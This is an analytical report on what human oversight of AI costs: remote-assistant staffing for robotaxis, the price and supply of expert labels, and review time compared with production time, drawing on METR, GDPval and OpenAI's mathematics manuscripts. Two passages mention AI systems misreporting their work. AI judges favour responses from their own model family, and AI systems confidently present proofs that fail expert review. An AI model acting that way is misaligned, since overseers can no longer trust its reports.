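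Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 assistants gives about 43 vehicles per assistant. This supervision ratio reflects how many assistants Waymo provides. It doesn't measure fan-out, which is how many vehicles each assistant could handle.

The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant also depends on which vehicles are counted. Some of the 3,000 are charging or parked at any moment and probably send few requests. The fleet drives about 23,800 miles an hour on average. If vehicles on the road averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 would be driving at once, or 23 per assistant on duty. The number would be higher on a busy evening than at four in the morning.

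Counting employees instead of posts lowers the ratio further. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or training. That would be about 10 vehicles per assistant employed. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so some of them may not be free for routine requests.

The most important missing figure is how often the vehicles need help. Waymo's numbers work out to about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an assistant is on duty. If each ride led to one request that took 20 seconds to answer, an assistant would be busy for 11 minutes an hour. With five requests per ride, it would be 57 minutes. Both are compatible with 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles, so that ratio doesn't show whether the team has plenty of spare capacity or almost none.

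### The rate that seven companies withheld

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies developing driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one question, he requested internal standards, including the ratio of assistants to vehicles. In another, he asked how often assistance sessions occurred, for instance per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the vehicle's driving plan.

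All seven companies declined to say how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. His staff followed up, but none of the companies supplied this rate, though several gave figures for communication delays.

They gave various reasons in their letters. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that the frequency varies and that it was confident in its procedures. It regards operational details as proprietary and offered a private briefing. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that comparisons could mislead because companies have no standard way of measuring such rates. It also claimed confidentiality.

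Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information as general reasons for withholding details. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and said that some of the requested information would reveal trade secrets. Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

Waymo made the fullest case against disclosing a rate. It wrote in its letter that a rate would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. It also argued that the number of requests is not material to how well its vehicles drive, because a vehicle usually resolves the question itself before an assistant answers, and may request help even when it could proceed confidently without it.

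This argument has some force for judging safety, since a cautious vehicle may drive well and still request help often, while a reckless one may never request it. Markey's office disagrees and considers frequent assistance a reason to doubt companies' claims about autonomy. For staffing, however, the request rate is essential. Waymo evidently agrees, since it wrote in its letter that it keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day to ensure adequate staffing. An outsider would need the number of requests that assistants answer and the time each takes, excluding requests that vehicles resolve before an assistant responds.

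May Mobility's objection about comparability is also reasonable, because the companies' assistants do different jobs and a single ratio would treat them as the same. In its letter, Waymo describes exchanges that typically last only seconds. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour, which occupies one person with one vehicle. But this difference is a reason to publish definitions alongside the rates, and confidentiality is the stronger reason for withholding them.

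The companies were more open about working conditions. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in active work. These facts help estimate capacity, but the letters contain almost no data for calculating the burden.

Markey had also asked for the average and worst-case times between a vehicle's request and a person's first response. The worst case would show what happens when many vehicles request help at once. Waymo gave a median one-way signal time of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. It described the average total response time as "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case.

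Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped vehicles get around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share had fallen to about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the vehicles have become better at avoiding obstacles. But without the total number of interactions, we can't tell whether remote assistants have less work. The total could have risen if other kinds of request grew enough.

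Zoox gave the clearest account of what happens when demand exceeds capacity. In its letter, the company says it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If necessary, it brings in more assistants, transfers sessions to another centre, or lowers demand by making fewer robotaxis available.

Remote assistants can give bad advice even when there are enough of them. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A supervision ratio would not show whether that assistant was rushed or simply made a mistake.

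### A ratio for software agents

Microsoft uses the term "human-agent ratio" for the balance between people and AI agents at work. This is close to the supervision ratio, but software agents are harder to count than cars. If the insurer split each claims agent into three, one to read documents, one to assess the claim and one to arrange payment, it would have 150 agents. With the same number of escalations, it would still need 6.67 people, so the number of agents per person would rise from 7.5 to 22.5 without any change in the work.

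Idle agents distort the count as well. If six agents each wait for input 80% of the time, on average only 1.2 are working at once. A useful report of the human-agent ratio would therefore state whether it counts all agents or only those working, and whether it counts everyone on the payroll or only the people on duty. It would also give the number of escalations per agent and the time each takes.

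Anthropic measured six hours of work by employees' software agents for every hour the employees worked. This ratio describes how people use agents, but it doesn't establish that anyone can supervise six of them well. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the number of agents per person and test how well people notice problems, as Xu and colleagues did with drones.

The insurer could run a small version of this test, for example by giving reviewers four, eight and twelve agents on different days, in varying order, and planting the same proportion of errors in the agents' work each time. The highest number of agents at which reviewers still caught enough of the errors would be a better guide to staffing than 7.5, which is based only on timings.

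Olsen and Wood measured activity time and fan-out directly, then used the equation to calculate how much effort each interaction took. Their method can also be used to check the insurer's recorded review time. If the reviewers could keep up with only five agents, each needing attention every 30 minutes, the implied interaction time would be 6 minutes. The recorded 4 minutes would then leave out 2 minutes of work per review, perhaps time spent noticing the request and remembering the claim.

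## Pricing expert feedback and finding the experts

So far we have assumed that any of the insurer's reviewers can handle any claim. Suppose instead that a fifth of the 800 daily reviews need a specialist, such as a doctor or a building surveyor, who costs the insurer €150 an hour. These 160 reviews take 10.7 hours and cost €1,600. The other 640 take 42.7 hours and cost €1,920 at the usual €45 an hour. The daily cost of bare review time rises from €2,400 to €3,520, although the total time is still 53.3 hours.

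The insurer can easily budget for the extra €1,120, but finding 10.7 hours of specialists' time every working day may be harder. AI developers also have to pay for and find experts when they buy expert feedback labels, and most public figures on prices and supply come from that market.

### From hourly pay to the price of a label

The price of one usable label is:

P = [(w × m/60) / (1 − r) + F/n] / (1 − g)

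Here *w* is the expert's hourly pay, *m* is the minutes per label and *r* is the share of labels that the buyer rejects. *F* is the amount spent on training experts and checking their work, and *n* is the number of usable labels. *g* is the supplier's margin, the share of the client's payment that the supplier keeps for its own recruiters, other costs and profit. If each item needs *k* labels, the price per item is k × P.

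Suppose the insurer wants to test its agents on 1,000 past decisions about medical claims, with three doctors judging each one. It would need 3,000 usable labels.

| Step | Calculation | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's time | 6 minutes at €100 an hour | €10.00 |
| Rejected labels | a fifth rejected, so €10 / 0.8 | €12.50 |
| Training and checking | €7,500 spread over 3,000 labels | €15.00 |
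| Supplier's margin | a third of the client's price, so €15 / (2/3) | €22.50 |
| Three labels per decision | 3 × €22.50 | €67.50 |

A label that takes €10 of a doctor's time ends up costing €22.50, and the whole test costs €67,500. This assumes that doctors are paid for rejected labels. If they aren't, the price falls, but doctors earn less per hour worked.

The time it takes to judge one item varies enormously. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a human labelling cost of $0.083 per TikTok comment at £9 an hour, which works out to about 25 seconds each. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI systems' work with that of human experts. A first grading took 109 minutes on average, about 260 times as long as labelling a comment.

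The lower of two quotes can turn out to cost more once rejected work is counted. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared ways of labelling whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, and local students cost $68.75. But the researchers had to pay all the crowdworkers and used only some of their answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Per 100 correct answers, the paper reports that crowdworkers were again cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13. A buyer comparing quotes needs to know which unit each supplier is using.

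Checking annotators' work adds labour even when none of it is rejected. In *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant documents and images, annotators spent 10 minutes on each question and validators spent another 4. At the base rate of $7 an hour, labour came to $1.63 per question, including 47 cents for validation.

The best public evidence on the supplier's margin concerns Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to train and test AI systems. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investment-research profile, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what clients pay. Fortune (2025) reports a similar split at the start, when Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a developer, of which the developer received roughly 70%.

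### Why experts disagree, and how many labels to buy

Two doctors may label the same decision differently because one misread the file. They may also have guessed differently about a fact missing from the file, or interpreted "acceptable" differently because the instructions leave unclear whether it means safe or best available. Sometimes they hold different professional views, for instance on how long to try physiotherapy before surgery. Buying more labels helps with misreadings, since different people seldom make the same mistake, but the insurer has to write a clearer rule to settle what "acceptable" means.

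If each expert is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). The difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. A buyer can estimate it from how often two experts agree, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They often considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so taste could easily affect their judgments. If every comparison nevertheless had one right answer and two possible verdicts, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time, a majority of five 96%, and a majority of seven 98%, so each extra pair of labels would improve accuracy less than the pair before.

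The insurer can get the same majority of three for less by buying two labels and ordering a third only when the first two differ. With 71% agreement, it would need 2.29 labels per decision on average instead of 3, which would lower the price from €67.50 to about €52.

Narrower questions can reduce the number of labels much further. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts broke each professional task into 15 to 59 criteria, such as whether a report calculates a fee correctly, and marked each AI response yes or no on each one. When two more experts repeated 1,127 of these judgements, agreement reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The responses met about half of the criteria, so this corresponds to roughly 96% raw agreement. On the same assumptions as before, a single expert would be right about 98% of the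 time, as often as a majority of seven in GDPval.

However, much of the difficult judgement had gone into writing the criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage, and each task took an expert 10 to 20 hours. High agreement also doesn't prove that the experts are right. Three doctors who learned the same outdated rule would agree, and adding a label from a fourth doctor with the same training would not reveal the error.

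### Advertised pay, pay received and the price charged

Reports about expert pay mix up the advertised rate, the expert's earnings per hour worked, and the price a laboratory pays the supplier.

Advertised rates are the easiest to find. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects vacancies from many platforms, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms by field. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI, gives the pay ranges in Mercor's own advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* repeats rates that Bloomberg found.

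| Field | Lowest and highest platform median, per hour | Other advertised rates, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $37 to $180 | $110 to $250 (Mercor) |
| Law | $20 to $141 | $60 to $150 (Mercor); $400 for a civil rights attorney |
| Finance | $18 to $180 | $60 to $180 (Mercor) |
| Software | $30 to $110 | up to $120 |

Bloomberg found a rate of $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists, while the median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. The gaps between platforms partly reflect the countries they hire in. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by an oncologist at up to $500 an hour, but rates like this and the $400 for an attorney are maximums, and budgeting requires average rates.

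Pay received can be much lower. Contractors on one Mercor project told Business Insider that $16 an hour was particularly low, and some had previously earned as much as $60 on other projects. The company's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had claimed an average of $95. Both can be true, because an average over doctors and generalists can be far from what either group earns. Dagens PS, citing a Finnish broadcaster, reports that a company promised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. It also mentions complaints about unpaid tests and interviews. A lawyer who spends 4 unpaid hours on tests to get 16 hours of work at $100 an hour earns $80 an hour overall.

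Dataset papers give more precise figures, often for countries with lower wages. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal AI, hired two experts with master's degrees in law at $15 an hour and undergraduates at $7. It recruited them through an annotation service, so the workers may have received less. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $75 to revise or evaluate 80 items. The paper estimates this at 2.5 hours of work, or $30 an hour and 94 cents an item.

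Prices charged to laboratories are usually confidential, but they can be roughly calculated from experts' pay using Sacra's estimate of the contractors' share. If an expert receives $90 an hour, the client pays between $129 and $150. At Mercor's advertised pay range for doctors, the client would pay roughly $157 to $417. The insurer's €150 might therefore pay for a surveyor but not a doctor. This calculation applies a company-wide average to individual contracts, some of which will have a different split.

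### How many hours experts will give

The number of experts a supplier lists is a poor guide to how much work they will do. On its website, Mercor advertises more than 5 million experts, an average contracted rate of $90 an hour and more than $4 million in daily payouts. Sacra counts over 100,000 contractors hired to date and over 30,000 active each week. At $90 an hour, $4 million pays for about 44,000 hours a day, or about 5,600 people working full time. Active contractors would then work an average of about 7 to 10 hours a week each, depending on whether Mercor pays out five or seven days a week. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different dates and payouts may include bonuses.

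The insurer needs 53.3 specialist hours in a five-day week. If specialists each work 10 hours a week, it needs at least six, and some must be available in the daytime, when the claims arrive. The insurer should count the available hours separately for each speciality, because specialists can't all cover for one another. A surveyor, for example, cannot judge a cardiology claim.

Screening reduces the pool further. Wang and colleagues generally required their physicists and chemists to have a PhD from one of the world's top 100 universities, and their consultants to have two years at a leading firm or four years elsewhere. They ended up with 38 experts in eight countries, 20 of them in the United States. At 10 to 20 hours per task, the 80 tasks took 800 to 1,600 hours, or about 21 to 42 hours per expert, not counting the reviewers' time. *Xpertbench* (2026), another collection of professional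 tasks, required candidates to pass an examination and then complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. Its experts held 163 medical licences, but there could be very few doctors in any one speciality.

Work that takes an expert a few hours can take months to finish. MRMR assigned each annotator about 50 questions, or a little over 8 hours of work, but recommended no more than 10 questions a day, and the project took three months. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a test of AI systems across academic disciplines, paid 38 experts a total of $48,700, or about $1,280 each. It spread each expert's tasks over 30 to 60 days to limit errors from fatigue. General annotators can be much quicker to organise. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which labelled opinions in text, crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit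 took several weeks.

A buyer should record how many days pass between asking for an expert and receiving the first usable label, because experts can't help a scheme that starts before they are available. Recording this by language and field would also show where experts are scarce. Advertised pay is not a reliable sign of scarcity, since a high rate may only reflect local living costs. The supply of experts is also not global, even when the work is remote. Of the vacancies that AITraining.jobs listed, 96% were remote, but only 18% were open to people worldwide.

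The insurer would also compete with AI laboratories for experts. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) accounted for about 91% of Mercor's $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026. Dagens PS reports that Foody says the laboratories' demand is three to four times what his company can supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because talk of scarcity attracts recruits and supports high prices.

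### Whether higher pay adds expert time

If the insurer raised its offer from €150 to €200 an hour, it would probably find doctors for its 10.7 hours of work sooner. But a doctor who accepts might give up free evenings, leave another annotation project or see fewer patients. Training a new doctor takes years, so in the short run higher pay mostly changes how existing doctors spend their time.

There are signs of both effects. Wang and colleagues' experts often earned more per hour than full-time jobs in their fields paid, which could draw people away from those jobs. One doctor who works for Mercor says his hourly pay there matches his pay as a doctor. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), a doctor and four biomedical researchers labelled data for no extra pay during their regular working hours, so their employer lost those hours of other work.

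Other recruits have time to spare. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes white-collar workers who turned to Mercor in a weak job market, including some who disliked training AI but felt they had few alternatives. Their hours add to the supply, though many would presumably leave if hiring recovered. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, but we can't tell how many of their hours are new without knowing what they did before.

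The distinction matters more for a regulator than for the insurer. One company can outbid others for specialists, but if a law required every insurer in a country to have doctors review AI decisions, they would all be bidding for the same doctors, and much of the extra money could go into higher rates instead of more reviews. Suppliers could help by asking experts what they would otherwise have done with the time.

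### What AI-generated feedback costs

An AI model can also judge outputs, usually for much less. In the TikTok study, a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001, and a human label cost $0.083. The difference can be smaller with expensive models. In the sentiment study, crowdworkers received £0.41 for three labels on one example. The estimated cost of AI labelling was at most $0.0025 per example with a model run on the researchers' own hardware, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model at the time.

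Long documents cost more to judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, the AI judge cost an average of $0.27 per report. For ProfBench, judging half of the dataset with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46, or about a cent per criterion. A freely downloadable OpenAI model did the same work for $0.50 and scored only 1.5 percentage points lower on a measure combining agreement with the experts and lack of bias towards particular models. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cautions against treating such fees as the true cost, because running a model on a university's own cluster would have cost more than the researchers spent.

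Cheap labels can be wrong in consistent ways. AI judges tend to favour responses from their own model family, so Wang and colleagues measured this bias as well as agreement. Asking the same judge three times would not remove the bias. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

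Developers need human labels to find out whether an AI judge is accurate. DRBench Pro had ten annotators with PhD-level expertise check 3,695 judgements, with two independent labels planned for each. The judgements came from only 12 reports, but even at one minute per label, the planned 7,390 labels would take about 123 hours.

These human labels can cost more than all the AI labels they support. The TikTok study kept 1,200 human-labelled comments for evaluation, worth about $100 at $0.083 each. Labelling all 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28. Including the human labels raises the cost of each of the 24,774 AI labels available for training from about $0.001 to $0.005, which is still far cheaper than a human label.

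Experts can also spend their time on the cases where it helps most. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) focused a small amount of expert effort on items where several AI models disagreed, and the models used the feedback to revise their labelling instructions. The revised instructions outperformed ones that experts had written by hand. This method can miss errors that all the models share, because those items never reach an expert. A buyer can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the items where the models agree, and drawing a new sample whenever the task or the AI judge changes.

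## Comparing time to check with time to produce

People often say that AI output takes longer to check than to produce. They may be comparing checking time with the machine's running time, or with the time a person would need to do the same task.

The machine's running time shows whether a queue will grow. The insurer's 50 agents together escalate an action every 36 seconds, and each review takes 4 minutes, so the queue grows unless at least 6.67 people are reviewing. If faster software doubled the agents' output, the insurer would need twice as many reviewers, even though each review still took 4 minutes.

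Whether delegation saves labour depends on how long the review takes compared with how long a person would need to do the work. Suppose an agent spends 10 seconds on a piece of work that would take a claims handler 12 minutes, then escalates it for a 4-minute review. The review takes 24 times as long as the agent's work, but the insurer still saves 8 minutes of labour.

### The break-even point

Let *R* be the verification time and *p* the share of outputs that pass. *H* now stands for the time a person needs to do one task unaided, not for total reviewing hours as before. If a reviewer checks every output and somebody redoes the failures, the human time per finished task is:

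R + (1 − p)H

Delegation saves time when this is less than *H*, which simplifies to p > R/H.

With *H* at 12 minutes, *R* at 4 and 90% of outputs passing, a finished task takes 4 + 0.1 × 12, or 5.2 minutes. Delegation would save time as long as more than a third of outputs passed. If a review took 10 minutes instead, the total would be 11.2 minutes and the break-even pass rate 83%. The insurer would then save only 48 seconds per task, and a modest drop in the agents' accuracy would eliminate that saving.

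Doing the 800 daily escalations by hand would take 160 hours. Delegating them takes 69.3 hours, with 53.3 hours for review and 16 hours for redoing rejected work. The review time of 4 minutes per escalation includes routine follow-up but not redoing the work from scratch, so a staffing plan needs to show those 16 hours separately.

Even a perfect agent's work would still take time *R* to review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job. With 10-minute reviews, perfect agents would save the insurer another 1.2 minutes per task, while cutting the review to 4 minutes would save 6 minutes.

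The formula leaves out the time a person spends instructing the AI system and waiting for it. If that came to 2 minutes per task, 10-minute reviews could never save time, because instructing, waiting and reviewing would use up the 12 minutes before anyone redid a failed task.

It also assumes that every failure means starting again. A reviewer can often correct one wrong figure and keep the rest. If corrections took 3 minutes, a task with a 10-minute review would take 10.3 minutes on average, and the break-even point would fall from 83% to 33%. A designer should therefore record how many outputs fail and how long they take to correct.

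### When reviewers miss errors

The example so far assumes that reviewers catch every error. Suppose instead that they catch 70% of the bad outputs. Of every 100 outputs, 10 are bad, and reviewers send 7 of those back to be redone and miss 3. Recorded human time falls from 5.2 minutes per task to 4.84, because staff redo less work, and the share of outputs that pass rises from 90% to 93%. The insurer's dashboard would show both changes as improvements, even though the reviewing had become worse.

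If each missed error later took an hour to fix, the 3 missed errors per 100 tasks would add 1.8 minutes per task, for a total of 6.64 minutes. With 10-minute reviews, the total would be 12.64 minutes, and the insurer would save time by doing the work by hand.

Lijo suggests reporting how large the loss from a missed error can be before delegation stops being worthwhile. The insurer saves 7.16 recorded minutes and lets through 0.03 errors per task, so delegation is worthwhile if the loss from a missed error is equivalent to less than 239 minutes of work, or about four hours. With 10-minute reviews, the limit is 39 minutes. Handlers also make mistakes when working alone, so only the additional errors from delegation count. If a handler working alone got one task in 100 wrong, the four-hour limit would rise to nearly six hours.

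Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a consulting task that OpenAI's GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer takes less than 47 minutes.

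In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer stops when further checking would take more time than it is likely to save. Under this rule, a more accurate AI system makes the work faster, but the share of all outputs that go out with an undetected error stays the same until the system is accurate enough to need no checking. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair and 10 hours to undo when missed, checking becomes unnecessary at an error rate of about 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that a system has reached that rate, a reviewer would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

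In the model, with the same figures, a reviewer who believes the system is ten times as accurate as it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo found the same pattern in AI reviewers checking financial briefs. Reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%, let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, whose attention may fail in other ways.

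### Professional tasks in GDPval

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, gives values for *R* and *H* across many kinds of office work. Its speed analysis covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations.

Experts with an average of 14 years' experience reported how long each task took them, and other professionals checked the figures. The tasks took an average of 404 minutes. For *R*, the researchers used 109 minutes, the time that monitoring software recorded for a first grading. The break-even point is 109/404, or 27%.

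An output passed if a grader preferred it to the human expert's work. The table shows each arrangement's speed as a multiple of an unaided expert's, so a value below 1 means the arrangement was slower.

| Model | Outputs that passed | Running time only | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
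| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o fell below the break-even point, so using it took experts longer than doing the work themselves, and o4-mini was barely above it. With GPT-5, reviewing the output and redoing failed work took 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 355 minutes per task, which saved 49 minutes. Asking the model to try again helps only if it passes fairly often, because each attempt needs another review. GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average to pass, and eight reviews take more than 14 hours.

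The ratio of 90 for GPT-5 compares the expert's working time with the model's running time and leaves out the time spent checking. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, so one copy working without a break would keep 24 reviewers busy.

The result depends at least as much on what counts as acceptable as on the model. The pass mark was strict, since it failed outputs that were worse than an expert's but still usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If staff redid only that share of the losing outputs, about 82% of all outputs would pass and experts would work roughly 2.2 times as fast.

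The times are uncertain too. Graders compared several pieces of work and justified their choices, which may take longer than checking one output. They were also new to the task, unlike a professional who has just delegated it. But nobody held them responsible for errors they missed, which may have made them faster. The experts' times were self-reported. A summary table in the paper gives a longer average of 9.49 hours for these tasks, which would lower the break-even point to 19%. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

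These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should pass more often. But because review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model could make experts only 3.7 times as fast. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a more direct measure for the same 220 tasks, which is the recorded time experts spent working with AI. That time includes setup, prompting, waiting, review and correction, so there is no need to add up separate estimates.

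### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also timed whole tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed.

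Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. An organisation that asks its staff whether delegation saves time could easily get the wrong answer.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% of them reported reading every line of AI-written code. Yet screen recordings showed that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of their time when they used AI. For a task that took 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so the developers would have been 8% slower even without that work. They spent another 4% of their time waiting for the AI, and more time writing prompts and testing code, some of which they then threw away. Timing only the review would have missed much of the time that delegation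 took.

The 19% figure describes the effect on a typical task. Lijo's reanalysis of the same data found that total hours rose by 24%, which is more useful for planning staff. It also found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

Becker and colleagues caution against applying their result to other settings. These developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, so *H* was low, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge.

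METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

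Some developers also struggled to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent runs for an hour and its user spends 10 minutes on it, *R* should include the 10 minutes and any time lost switching between tasks, but not the rest of the hour. Elapsed time was a reasonable measure when people waited for an answer, but it isn't when they run several agents at once.

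In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median 3x gain in speed and a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. METR doubts the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Medicine and research

Physicians in a 2025 study by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo summarises, spent 119 seconds longer on each case when they had AI and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. This is a loss if only time is measured, but a hospital might accept two more minutes per case in exchange for better decisions. It would then need to add those minutes to its staffing plan.

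In research, the length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Checking a one-line claim may require a new experiment, while a colleague may be able to check a long table by rerunning a calculation in seconds. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) attributes the differences to a contribution's novelty, the available evidence, the researcher's expertise and the consequences of relying on the result. It also warns that AI can lead researchers to work in fields they do not know well, where checking takes them longer.

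*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which describes using AI to settle a question about a machine-learning method, shows that checking can take up AI time as well as human time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took 12.5 hours to answer 21 verification prompts, an average of almost 36 minutes each, compared with about 26 minutes for prompts that explored ideas. Having AI models criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of success but did not catch every error, so the researchers still had to check the work themselves.

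Pass rates in research can be low. For the First Proof test, 11 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. At that rate, delegation would save time only if checking a proof took less than a fifth of the time needed to find one.

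### Why some work is cheap to check

Checking is quick when someone can state in advance what a correct output looks like and a machine can test for it. A developer who has written good tests for a function can run them in seconds on any number of attempts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats whether output can be tested this way as separate from whether the task is new. An agent can correct its own work on a new algorithm by running a test suite, but a person still has to read a routine report.

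At the insurer, software can add up an invoice and compare the total with the policy limit, but a person has to look at photographs and judge whether a pipe burst suddenly or leaked for years. If the agent attached the relevant policy clause and photographs to each escalation, the reviewer wouldn't spend time searching for them, although somebody would have to check occasionally that the agent wasn't leaving out inconvenient evidence.

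Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the time spent writing them counts toward *W*, the oversight work outside individual reviews. The insurer can spread that time over thousands of invoices, but for a single unusual claim, reading the file would be quicker than writing a test.

Sometimes work is hard to check because the evidence does not exist yet. For example, nobody can confirm this week whether a repair will last ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verifying work separately from the cost of automating it, and identifies faster feedback as one way to make more work checkable.

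Checking a mathematical proof can take very little work or a great deal, depending on how the proof is written. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, an expert has to follow the argument and fill in the steps its author considered obvious.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection containing both kinds of proof. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main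 results came with a Lean version.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. When results depend on one another, someone checking one manuscript may have to check several, so the average time per manuscript is a poor guide to how long that will take.

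Even finding the manuscripts worth checking took effort. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Another mathematician found it overwhelming to read even the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long.

The two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about this release. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean version. If checking each one took 40 hours, an illustrative figure, the total would be about 8,600 hours, or nearly five years for one full-time mathematician. No single mathematician could cover all the fields involved. The model can produce another result in a few hours, so the queue will grow.

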